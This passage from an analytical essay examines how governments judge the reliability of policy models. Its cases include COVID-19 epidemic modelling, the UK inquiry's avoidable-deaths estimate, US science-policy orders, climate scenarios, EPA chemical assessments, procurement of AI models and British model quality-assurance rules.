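Ferguson acknowledged in March 2020 that the program was thousands of lines of undocumented C code, written more than 13 years earlier. The team released a cleaned-up version in late April, with help from engineers at Microsoft. Software engineers then attacked it as hard to read and harder to test. They also found that two runs with the same settings could give different results, even when those settings fixed the program's random numbers. Ferguson's defenders replied that epidemic simulations are random anyway and that policy relied on averages over many runs.

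Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the released code and published a certificate stating that his numbers mostly differed from those in Report 9 by less than 5%. This was good evidence that the published figures came from the program and its stated inputs. It could not show that the inputs were right, and he had to use the tidied code because the original was not public. He published the certificate about two months after the lockdown began, and nobody outside the team could have run the check while ministers were deciding.

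*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling et al., 2021) identified the 19 most important of the model's 940 parameters and varied them together over many runs. The model amplified the uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. Three parameters accounted for as much as two-thirds of the variation in the output: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how quickly cases isolate, and how well distancing works. Some results fell into two clusters, one with a large epidemic and one with a small one. The 55% and 60% lockdowns above show how this can happen.

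Report 9 contained tables for several values of R0, but no analysis of this kind. Whether that was a serious fault depends on the decision. Ministers had to choose between mitigation and suppression, and mitigation would have overwhelmed the hospitals even if demand for critical care had been only a third of the projection. The report was adequate for that choice, provided its assumptions about severity were roughly right. It was much less suitable for predicting how many people would die under a lockdown, and it did not address the harm from closing schools for months.

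Quinn and colleagues, 37 critics of the pandemic measures, object more broadly that the standard framework assumes everybody is susceptible at the start. They add that most models ignored the seasons, so a modelled epidemic would follow the same course whether it started in January or July. They present these points as their own scientific opinions and accept that other researchers disagree. Their biggest concern is that governments had no way to keep testing the models against reality. That is a fair complaint about projections, but the United States did build a system for testing forecasts.

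### The US Forecast Hub and its scores

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and began collecting forecasts in April 2020. Each week, teams from universities, companies and elsewhere submitted predictions in the same format for each state and for the country. For deaths, each team gave 23 points of a probability distribution for each of the coming weeks. The hub had the forecasts on file before the outcomes were known, so teams could not adjust them afterwards.

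The Hub's organisers scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and adds a larger penalty when the outcome falls outside a range. They compared each team with a naive baseline, and a team had to beat it to add anything. The baseline assumed that the coming weeks would resemble the last one, with a range based on how much the numbers had moved before.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the 27 models with a long enough record did no better than the baseline. The accuracy of individual models also varied a great deal between places and periods, so an official who picked last month's best model could easily have had a poor one next month. The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, was the most consistently accurate.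 For most of the period, it took the middle value of the forecasts at each point. Because teams make different mistakes, combining their forecasts cancels some of them.

Forecasts quickly became less accurate as they extended further ahead. Errors were three to five times larger at 20 weeks than at one week, and Report 9 covered two years.

Forecasts of cases fared worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline, and the combined forecasts again did best. But the 95% ranges, which should miss one outcome in twenty, missed more than half during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ranges were far too narrow when cases started to climb, which is when hospital managers most need a warning. An average over the whole pandemic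 hides this because it includes many quiet weeks, which are easy to forecast.

One reason for these failures is that forecasting cases requires predicting changes in both the virus and people's behavior. A new variant can arrive, a governor can close bars, and frightened residents can stay home before being told to.

*Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (Crouch, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 staff of health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington state. Some had stopped using models that made inaccurate or inconsistent predictions during the pandemic. Small counties have too few cases for a reliable local forecast, and pooling their cases with their neighbours' produces a forecast for a wider area instead. One state official thought policymakers should not trust COVID forecasts much, because they were "still not very good". This is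 an opinion about usefulness, but it is consistent with the Hub's scores at the moments that mattered most.

### Twenty-three thousand deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. It concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. The Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) says modelling "shows" that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

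The figure came from Ferguson's evidence and from a paper by members of his group. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, fitted a model to data on deaths, hospital patients and tests. When they changed the timing of the measures in the model, first-wave deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. The number of lives saved could therefore be from about 10,000 to 33,000, even if the model's structure is right. Neither the inquiry's announcement nor the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* includes this range.

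*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, Oxford academics who have long criticised the use of models in the pandemic, attacked the 23,000 figure in February 2026. They argued that the model relies on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They also argued that it mixes the effect of the law with that of voluntary changes, since many people had already cut their travel and contacts before 23 March. Finally, they accused the inquiry of contradicting itself by criticising ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts and then presenting a scenario as historical fact.

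The critics' remaining objection, that the figure did not come from a peer-reviewed study, is mistaken, since Knock and colleagues published their estimate in *Science Translational Medicine*. But peer review doesn't make a counterfactual estimate testable, so this correction doesn't affect the critics' main argument.

Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, supported part of the criticism. It objected to the claim in the inquiry's executive summary that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" by 48%, but took no position on when the lockdown should have started. It also asked Ferguson what the model had changed. He confirmed that the model had brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government had announced on 16 March. The inquiry's summary had mentioned only the lockdown.

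The modelled alternative has voluntary measures on 9 March and a lockdown on 16 March. A future minister who followed the summary would skip the week of voluntary measures and go straight to lockdown, which is a different policy. If voluntary changes were already slowing the virus before 23 March, some of the 23,000 would be due to earlier advice rather than an earlier lockdown.

Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied that the wording was "too definitive" (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). He noted that the main body of the report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and promised stronger checks on future summaries. He stood by the conclusion because, he said, Hallett had based it on all the written and oral evidence and used the model only as an illustration. He added that the paper had not made clear that it moved the voluntary measures too, and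 that Ferguson's clarification did not change the inquiry's position.

Connah's defence works for the direction of the effect but not for its size. If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by more than three, so an earlier stop would almost certainly have meant fewer deaths in that wave. But this simple calculation implies a reduction of about 70%, not 48%. It ignores, among other things, that people already staying at home would have slowed the virus that week anyway. Two reasonable methods give very different numbers, and England's actual death toll cannot show which is right, because both estimate the effect of an earlier stop that did not happen. A close fit to the real deaths cannot show this either, for the same reason that a trial at £4 could not show which of the two toll models was right.

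The end date of 1 July also matters, because a smaller first wave leaves more people susceptible to the second. Rice and colleagues found that in CovidSim some measures that reduced the first peak led to more deaths in the long run. Vaccines arrived within a year, which made postponing infections far more valuable, but nobody knew in March 2020 that they would arrive so soon.

### What modellers and officials said went wrong

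Almost all the evidence on how governments used this modelling comes from people's recollections. Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, found 33 studies that reflected on whether modelling had helped decisions. None measured objectively whether it had, and 31 were modellers' accounts of their own work.

Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, interviewed 15 modellers and 12 advisers or policymakers in 13 countries, and asked many of them to name their biggest mistake with modelling. One regretted having let policymakers express more certainty than the models supported. Others regretted using worst cases to justify decisions, relying on a single model, or leaving out social and economic effects. Still others had underestimated deaths or played down the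 models' results. A general rule to trust models less would have corrected some of these mistakes and made others worse.

Several failures began before anyone ran a model. Graham Medley chaired SPI-M-O, the modelling group that reported to the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). According to openDemocracy, he told the inquiry that the government had not shared its policies with the modellers or told them what it would count as success. The inquiry agreed that the lack of clearly stated objectives had limited SAGE's usefulness, though it rated the advice as high-quality. Without an objective, modellers can project deaths under each option but cannot say which option comes closest to what ministers want.

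Requiring several groups to agree also took time. Ferguson complained to the inquiry that his team published its first estimate of the infection's fatality rate on 11 February 2020, while SPI-M-O included one in its consensus statement only after 1 March. The Forecast Hub shows the value of combining models, but it already had a weekly routine when each new wave arrived, whereas the British groups had to compare their estimates from scratch. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows more than twentyfold in nearly three weeks.

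Results then passed through several people before they informed a decision. Ferguson states in his main evidence that he had no discussions with ministers at any point in the pandemic (Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*). He thinks scientists should advise on the effects of policies but not campaign for them, partly because they have no more democratic right to decide than anyone else. The civil servants who supported SPI-M-O knew that many people would relay its findings, so they agreed the wording of slide headings with the Cabinet Office and checked that an official who read only the headings would still understand the message. In the inquiry's executive summary, "could have" became "would have", so someone who read only the summary would misunderstand the finding.

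Modellers have no agreed way to show uncertainty to officials. In a companion paper, *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) report that many teams stopped drawing a central line on their graphs because officials fixed on its exact values. New Zealand's modellers drew 10 to 15 possible epidemics on one graph. In South Korea, however, officials faced with several estimates asked whether the numbers were going up or down, and the modellers went back to showing a single best curve.

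A larger survey suggests that the audience explains part of the difference. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, recruited 143 people from 46 countries, most of whom had taken part in discussions of COVID-19 policy. In high-income countries, 18 of 25 respondents said that an explicit statement of uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast, compared with 3 of 13 in low-income countries. Only 1 of 33 respondents in high-income countries said they had not understood the methods themselves, but 4 of 19 in low-income countries did. These groups are small, and because the researchers found respondents largely through modelling networks, the results would probably differ among ministers.

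Officials in the survey most often reported receiving projections of an intervention's effect, which 80 of 123 respondents mentioned. Slightly fewer mentioned projections of the epidemic's peak. One policymaker described the real question as "a binary decision", such as whether to order more tests. The Hub's forecasts did not compare such options. Respondents in every income group wanted to talk to the people who had built the model. Few found scientific papers convenient in a crisis, though one respondent valued them as proof that somebody had done the work.

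### Publishing the advice

The inquiry made 19 recommendations, four of which concern how scientific advisers work across the UK. In the one on openness, it asks all four governments to publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups at the earliest opportunity in a major emergency. This applies to economic and social advice as well as scientific advice. Governments may withhold material for good reasons such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal privilege.

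The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it broadly agreed with the recommendations. It pointed out that SAGE's advice had been public since 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began. Guidance from 2024 commits the government to publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", and it now promises to try to do so as soon as practicable. But it reserves the right to hold advice back after weighing the nature of the emergency, "the maturity of the technical advice and public opinion".

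The last two considerations go well beyond the inquiry's examples. Advice in the first weeks of an epidemic is always immature, so a government could have used this test to withhold Report 9. Public opinion is an even weaker reason, since it would let ministers keep advice secret because people might object to it. The government is right that publishing a rough early estimate could cause harm, for example by starting a rush on shops. Publishing the estimate with its range and assumptions would avoid much of that risk.

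The inquiry also wanted a register of experts for emergencies, updated through open calls for applications. This would partly address the complaint by Quinn and colleagues that policymakers relied on a small subset of experts. The government already keeps a register and promised to improve its selection in 2026, but it described open calls as a longer-term ambition because assessing a large pool of applicants would take time and money. It said it had already made the changes to the representation of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at SAGE.

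The remaining recommendation in Hallett's (2025) *Core decision-making and political governance* is to give advisers clear terms, payment if they have to leave their normal jobs, and help with security. Hallett noted that most advisers had worked unpaid, and she defended the public's right to criticise their advice but not to threaten them. The government has promised to update its terms and support for advisers by 2027, with guidance on when to compensate universities and companies whose staff spend long periods on SAGE.

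## How can justified distrust be told apart from convenient distrust?

The Dutch agriculture minister had a sound scientific objection to her nitrogen model and a strong political reason to dislike its results. This combination is common because people rarely examine a model that gives the results they hoped for.

A government may reject a model for any of five reasons. The model may be inaccurate, like the COVID-19 forecasts that did no better than a naive baseline. It may be reasonably accurate but unsuitable for a particular use, as several reviewers concluded about using AERIUS for single permits. It may contain value judgements that the government does not share. Officials may distrust whoever made it. Or they may dislike its conclusion, which does not justify rejecting the model because an unwelcome result is no less likely to be true.

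Each of the other four reasons for distrust has a remedy. Officials can test the model against outcomes, choose a tool that suits the decision, change the disputed values openly and run the model again, or have somebody independent check the maker's work. A government that shows no interest in any of these probably distrusts the model only because it dislikes the conclusion.

### Value judgements inside a model

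A set of equations can contain values, and the philosopher Heather Douglas explained how in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Evidence is never conclusive, so somebody must decide how much is enough, and Douglas argues that the answer should depend partly on how bad the consequences of each mistake would be.

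Suppose officials are deciding whether to restrict a chemical. Restricting a harmless one would waste £10 million, and allowing a harmful one would do £90 million of damage. An official who accepts these figures would restrict the chemical if the probability of harm exceeded 10%, the point at which the expected losses are equal (0.1 × 90 = 0.9 × 10). An official who puts the damage at £10 million would want a probability above 50%. If the evidence suggests 30%, the two will reach opposite decisions without either making a scientific mistake.

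Scientists also make such choices while producing the evidence. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven pathologists, brought together at the paper industry's request, could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they took a majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. The more borderline growths a pathologist counts as cancer, the more the result favours protecting the public over sparing industry possible costs.

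The philosopher Ernan McMullin thought scientists should leave the consequences of error to the people who apply their work. Douglas replies that those people never see the borderline slides, so they cannot weigh a risk that someone has already taken for them. This seems right for policy models, whose makers settle many such questions before a number reaches a minister. *Inductive Risk*, a later paper on the debate, gives a narrow reading of Douglas's argument, but even on that reading the argument creates a problem for scientific policy advice.

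Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence is enough but cannot serve as evidence. An elected government may therefore ask its agency to worry less about missed hazards and more about needless regulation, but it should not conclude that a chemical is harmless because restricting it would be expensive. The Dutch argument over whether the farmer or the heath should bear the risk of uncertainty was largely legitimate by this standard.

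### Why weak officials like numbers

Officials present model results as plain arithmetic even though the models contain many judgements. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials whose authority is secure can rely openly on their own judgement, while those who face suspicious legislators, courts and rival agencies prefer a calculation that follows fixed rules, because it looks impersonal and they can defend it without asking anybody to trust them.

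Porter compared French state engineers of the nineteenth century with the US Army Corps of Engineers. The French engineers were a secure elite who calculated costs and benefits but kept plenty of discretion. The Corps had to justify its dams and harbours to Congress and to powerful opponents, and its cost-benefit analysis became more rigid and uniform as the attacks continued. A few historical cases cannot establish a general law, but the Dutch ministry fits the pattern well, because it set AERIUS's cut-off as low as the software allowed for fear of losing in court.

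On Porter's account, distrust of officials leads to the false precision that later makes people distrust the model. Scrapping the model and returning to officials' own judgment will therefore work only where the public trusts the officials.

### From "secret science" to "gold standard science"

In 2018 the EPA proposed limiting its use of health studies whose raw data were not public, which the proposal's supporters called "secret science". The final rule, issued in January 2021, required the agency to give more weight to studies of how a dose affects health if outsiders could obtain the data and check the results. Companies that must pay to comply with a regulation have a fair claim to see the evidence for it, but many of these studies use medical information that researchers have promised to keep private.

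The best-known example was Harvard's Six Cities study of 1993, which linked soot to earlier death. The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the car industry fund jointly, had already arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data in confidence, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the result.

The rule lasted less than a month. A federal judge in Montana found that EPA had wrongly put it into force immediately, and on 1 February 2021 he struck it down at the new administration's request. The dispute over soot has continued. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that a federal appeals court refused the Trump administration's request to throw out the tighter limits set under Biden.

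President Trump's order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), covers far more than dose studies. It defines good science by nine criteria, including reproducibility, openness about error and unbiased peer review. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings, including source code, and must document how uncertainty passes through a model. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. Unlike the 2021 rule, the order protects sensitive personal information and does not single out studies with private data, although agencies do consider data transparency when they weigh evidence.

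Defenders of the order see it as overdue. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* quotes the institute's senior fellow Marlo Lewis calling the order "a sea-change in national policy" and points to its protection for employees with dissenting views. Critics doubt its premise. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of scientific associations, accepts that trust in science is lower than before the pandemic but notes that it had begun to rise again.

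The more serious objection is to the enforcement. A careful modeller would accept most of the criteria, but people with a stake in the answer decide who has broken them. Each agency head names a senior appointee to run the only process for judging alleged violations. The appointee can correct the science and refer staff for discipline, and may consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't have to. Agencies must also review their actions from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025, exactly the previous president's term.

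### A climate scenario and a chemical

The order's leading climate example is RCP8.5, a scenario from 2011 in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the scenario's creators meant it to represent the high end of futures without climate policy, roughly the 90th percentile. Some researchers nonetheless described it as "business as usual", which made an extreme case look like the expected one. Critics pointed out in 2017 that the scenario required coal use to increase fivefold.

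In April 2026 the scientists who design climate scenarios left emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 out of their new set, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. Trump said the projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But RCP8.5 was a projection that assumed a world without climate policy, and that assumption did not hold. Chris Smith, one of the designers, says it was not an implausible future in 2010.

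In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed to amend the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the government's main climate report, published in 2023. *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026) reports that the notice instructs agencies not to treat the worst-case scenario as likely, central or "policy-relevant".

The climate scientist Robert Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, agrees that the scenario is not central and says that the assessment never treated it as central, since it labels the scenario "Very High" on a five-level scale. He disagrees about whether it is "policy-relevant", because engineers design flood defences, and regulators stress-test banks, for events they don't expect. The scenario is also useful technically because a simulation with very high emissions reaches 4°C of warming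 sooner and shows what happens at that level. Kopp cites one projection, based on current policy and technology trends, of 2.0°C to 3.9°C of warming in 2100, the top of which is close to 4°C.

The order has also changed how EPA assesses chemicals. Since 1985, its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) has published toxicity estimates that regulators across the agency use. *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), a memo by EPA's deputy administrator, transfers this work to the offices that write the rules. He argues that such estimates involve "science policy judgments", such as how large a safety margin to add, and that one office should not make those judgments for every law.

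He also objects to stacking cautious assumptions. If analysts add a tenfold margin at each of four steps, the "safe" level ends up 10,000 times lower than their best estimate. Fotouhi reports the criticism that the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, was at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the body. If so, the value is a poor guide to what is safe. The old IRIS values will stay public with a disclaimer, and Fotouhi has told the offices to review past decisions that used them.

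His argument is close to Douglas's, since he openly says the numbers contain judgements. But the offices now making those judgements also have to defend the resulting rules, so they have more reason than IRIS had to reach a convenient number.

### Distrust of an AI provider

Distrust of a model's maker is a stronger reason against an AI adviser than against most policy models. An outside scientist could rerun Imperial College's epidemic code without trusting the people who wrote it. Nobody can check a language model's billions of parameters that way, and the company that hosts the model can usually change it at any time.

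The US government has acted on two versions of this worry, one of which concerns bias. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts. If Douglas is right, no supplier can meet the demand for neutrality literally, because even summarising studies of a chemical requires judging how much evidence justifies the word "harmful". The order offers a more workable alternative by letting suppliers disclose such judgements through documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results. Its wording covers partisan judgements of any kind, but its examples, such as diversity programmes, all come from the left.

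The other worry is that a developer can control its model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals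 ruling still stood in mid-November.

The worry about control is reasonable. An army that depends on software its supplier can alter gives that supplier some power over its operations, and a supplier that has objected to certain uses may be more likely to use that power. But the appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully, not on whether Claude gives accurate advice, so a civilian agency choosing an adviser should not treat the designation as evidence about Claude's accuracy. The gold standard order would not require the Pentagon to show its evidence, because the order applies to national security only as far as the agency head chooses.

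### Four tests

Nobody can observe a government's motives directly, but its conduct gives some evidence of them. Four questions help.

**Does the government apply the same standard to the alternative?** In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. The agency said it was relying on law and would leave the scientific disputes unresolved. *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) reports that it dropped a contested Energy Department report it had cited in the proposal. Yet EPA also used climate modelling to argue that ending all vehicle emissions would have only a "de minimis" effect on temperature and sea level, according to *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

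An agency that doubts climate science but relies on one piece of it should explain why that piece is sound. The states, cities and environmental groups suing EPA say they cannot check whether it is. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their July motion, which says the analysis rests on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs", though Menton considers the complaint trivial. If the motion is right, EPA fell short of the openness that the president's own order requires.

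The Dutch government would fail this test if it ignored 0.4 mol from a new barn but counted the 0.4 mol saved when a barn closes. Whether the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic is justified or convenient depends on how it treats other suppliers, since any company that hosts its own model can influence that model.

**Did the objection come before the unwelcome result?** By this test, the administration does fairly well on RCP8.5. Scientists had criticised the scenario in 2017, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House objected to it in 2018, five years before the assessment it now wants to amend. But *CWG Proposal to Reform NCA Process*, a draft plan for the next assessment, also complains that policymakers use these reports to justify policies that raise energy costs, which would be equally true of an accurate report.

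Timing is the weakest of the four tests, because people mostly inspect models whose results hurt their interests. The first committee to find AERIUS unfit for permits reported after the 2019 judgment had made permits hard to get, but later reviews largely agreed with it. Anthropic's power over its models was no secret before the dispute, but when the company asked for limits, the Pentagon learned something new about how it might use that power.

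**Does the government use uncertainty in both directions?** The 2023 assessment also includes a very low scenario, and the climate modellers' new set drops the lowest emissions as well as the highest. Kopp cites estimates that give a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5 watts in 2100 and a 1% chance of staying below 2.6, and he considers the very low scenario, at 1.9, less likely than the very high one. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) notes that the proposed amendment attaches no caveat to the very low scenario. Fotouhi's memo likewise discusses only errors that make chemicals look too dangerous.

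The test can also count against cautious agencies. The gold standard order cites a fisheries agency that adopted a worst-case projection for right whales even though it believed the projection was "very likely" wrong. A court overturned the agency's opinion. The test also applies to critics of the estimate of 23,000 avoidable COVID-19 deaths, since the true number could be higher as well as lower.

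A government may still decide that one kind of error matters more, as Douglas allows, but it should say so and not present that decision as a finding about probability. The climate amendment confuses the two when it moves from "implausible" to not "policy-relevant".

**Does something better replace the model?** Kopp wants the Sixth National Climate Assessment to settle the question of scenarios. The administration stopped work on the assessment in April 2025 and dismissed the staff drafting it, although the law requires a new one at least every four years. EPA has a replacement for IRIS that may suit particular laws better. But IRIS assessments have gone through independent peer review since 1996, and Fotouhi's memo doesn't require it for the new ones. The Dutch cabinet does better, because its emission targets would replace part of what AERIUS does and it still plans to use the model for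 larger projects.

Officials who reject a model without replacing it still have to assume something. If the toll city throws out the 5% figure and charges £4 anyway, it has guessed how drivers will respond without writing the guess down. An agency that drops an AI adviser it distrusts should at least ask the replacement, whether another company's model or its own staff, the same questions and compare the answers.

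## What do existing scientific standards ask of a policy model?

To reject a model fairly, an agency needs criteria that it would apply to any model, including one whose results it likes. Several bodies have written such criteria since the 1990s, often after an embarrassment. For logical reasons, none of these criteria requires proof that a model is true.

### Why nobody can prove a model true

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system such as arithmetic, where nothing outside can affect the result. A programmer can check the arithmetic inside a policy model, but the model also depends on inputs that nobody knows completely and assumptions that may fail in a new place. The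 US Department of Energy, which was then using models to judge a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, defined validation as showing that a model reflects how the real world behaves.

A good match with observations doesn't prove a model either, because a rival might match them equally well, like the two toll models at £4, or two errors might cancel out. Modellers also adjust their models' parameters until the results fit. Some hydrologists tried to guard against this by tuning a model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues objected that models usually fail this test and modellers then adjust them again, so the second half of the data is used for tuning too. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared a model's predictions with what had happened, and none of the five models had predicted accurately.

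Observations that fit a model still make it more credible, especially if they are numerous and varied. But the argument applies to every scientific theory, so an official can't use it to decide which models to rely on.

Parker (2020), a philosopher of science, offers a more usable question in *Model Evaluation*. She argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. On her main definition, it is adequate if people who use it in a given type of situation are very likely to achieve that purpose. She thinks it is a mistake even to speak of confirming a model, because most models contain simplifications that their makers know to be false. People who believe that a model is credible in general will also trust it for jobs it cannot do.

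The type of situation includes the users, their method and their circumstances. Parker imagines a model that predicts whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level within 48 hours. It might be adequate for US government forecasters who follow their usual method, with working computers, in a climate like today's. If any of these conditions changes, the model's adequacy has to be assessed again. Even a very accurate model can be inadequate if its users can't understand it. The Dutch committee that accepted the nitrogen models for calculating depositions but not for permits made this kind of judgement.

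Evaluators can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly, for instance by checking a sample of its predictions of a wind farm's output. They can't do that for a model of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident. They can test it on other substances in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result is weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor. For policy models that compare options, evaluators can usually run only this indirect kind of test.

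Climate scientists have applied the idea. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some of the newest climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other variables.

Parker acknowledges that evaluators usually combine their evidence without explaining why it is enough, and philosophers have not settled how to combine it. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that the approach can fail when the people who generate data are not the people who use it. Policy models with many users probably have the same problem, because their makers cannot test them for purposes they don't know about.

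### The railway contract behind the British rules

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport ran a competition for the right to operate trains on the West Coast main line, which had revenue of £720 million in 2009–10. A company might win by promising too much and then default, so the department required bidders to put up a "subordinated loan facility", money they would lose if they defaulted. Officials calculated the size of the loan with a model built for a different purpose, internal discussions of how to compensate operators when the economy did badly.

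The model contained an error, and the department did no extra checks when it began using the model for its new purpose. It also did not share the full model with the bidders, so they could not predict how much money they would need. On 15 August the department announced that First Group would get the contract. The existing operator, Virgin, went to court, and officials found the mistakes while preparing their defence. They cancelled the competition on 3 October.

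*Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, puts the cost of staff and advisers up to that December at £8.9 million. The auditors expected the final bill to be higher. They also found that staff disagreed about whether the loan was meant to protect taxpayers or to give bidders a reason to be careful, a disagreement that correcting the arithmetic would not have settled.

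The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the head of the Treasury's civil service, to review its models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that one named senior official be responsible for each "business-critical" model, meaning a model whose failure could cause serious financial, legal or reputational harm. It also recommended that important advice based on such a model should summarise how the model had been checked. Several of the organisations Macpherson's team consulted wanted analysts to be free to refuse a request when there was too little time or data for a sound answer.

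The Aqua Book followed in 2015, and the Government Analysis Function issued the current edition in June 2025. It defines four roles:

- The commissioner asks the question and signs a document setting out what the analysis must do.
- The analyst does the work and a first round of checks.
- The assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, checks it again.
- The approver confirms that the checking was adequate.

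A team may fill any role, but one person is accountable for each. On a small job one person may hold several roles, but the same person can't be both analyst and assurer. The analyst should also log each assumption, its effect on the result, the reason for it, and who made it and signed it off. In the toll city, the log would show who chose the 5%.

Checking must be in proportion to the risk, which depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Analysts can seldom reduce the harm, but more checking makes errors less likely. Review by an expert colleague may be enough for a simple calculation, while complex and risky work may need reviewers from outside government. Reusing an old model for a new question is one of the listed reasons for fresh checks. If the risk is still high and the work has to go ahead, the commissioner should fully understand that risk.

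The book uses "verification" and "validation", the two words that Oreskes and colleagues criticized, in weaker senses that don't imply a model is true. Verification checks that the analysis meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its use.

### Environmental models, Dutch checklists and climate vocabulary

EPA's *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) makes non-binding recommendations. The agency avoids the word "validation", for much the same reasons as Oreskes and colleagues, and uses "corroboration" instead. According to EPA's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices*, its staff evaluate whether a model is of "sufficient quality to inform a decision". They ask whether the underlying science is sound, whether the data are good enough, how closely the results match observations and whether the model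 suits the application.

EPA wants a model evaluated throughout its life, whereas review before publication happens once. EPA's *Model Evaluation* reports an expert panel's advice that each regulatory model should have an evaluation plan that reflects its scientific complexity, the precedent it might set and the likely effects of the regulation. The agency also has a legal reason to test its models. Oreskes and colleagues cite *Ohio v. EPA* (1986), in which a federal appeals court ruled against the government because it had made no effort to establish the reliability of a model used to set emission limits for power plants.

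The Dutch guidance came out of a scandal that resembled the later nitrogen dispute. In January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at RIVM, accused his own institute in the newspaper *Trouw* of relying on computer models that it had not tested enough against measurements. RIVM's environmental assessment branch and Utrecht University responded with a guide to assessing and communicating uncertainty, published in 2003. Arthur Petersen, who later proposed the nitrogen floor, co-wrote it.

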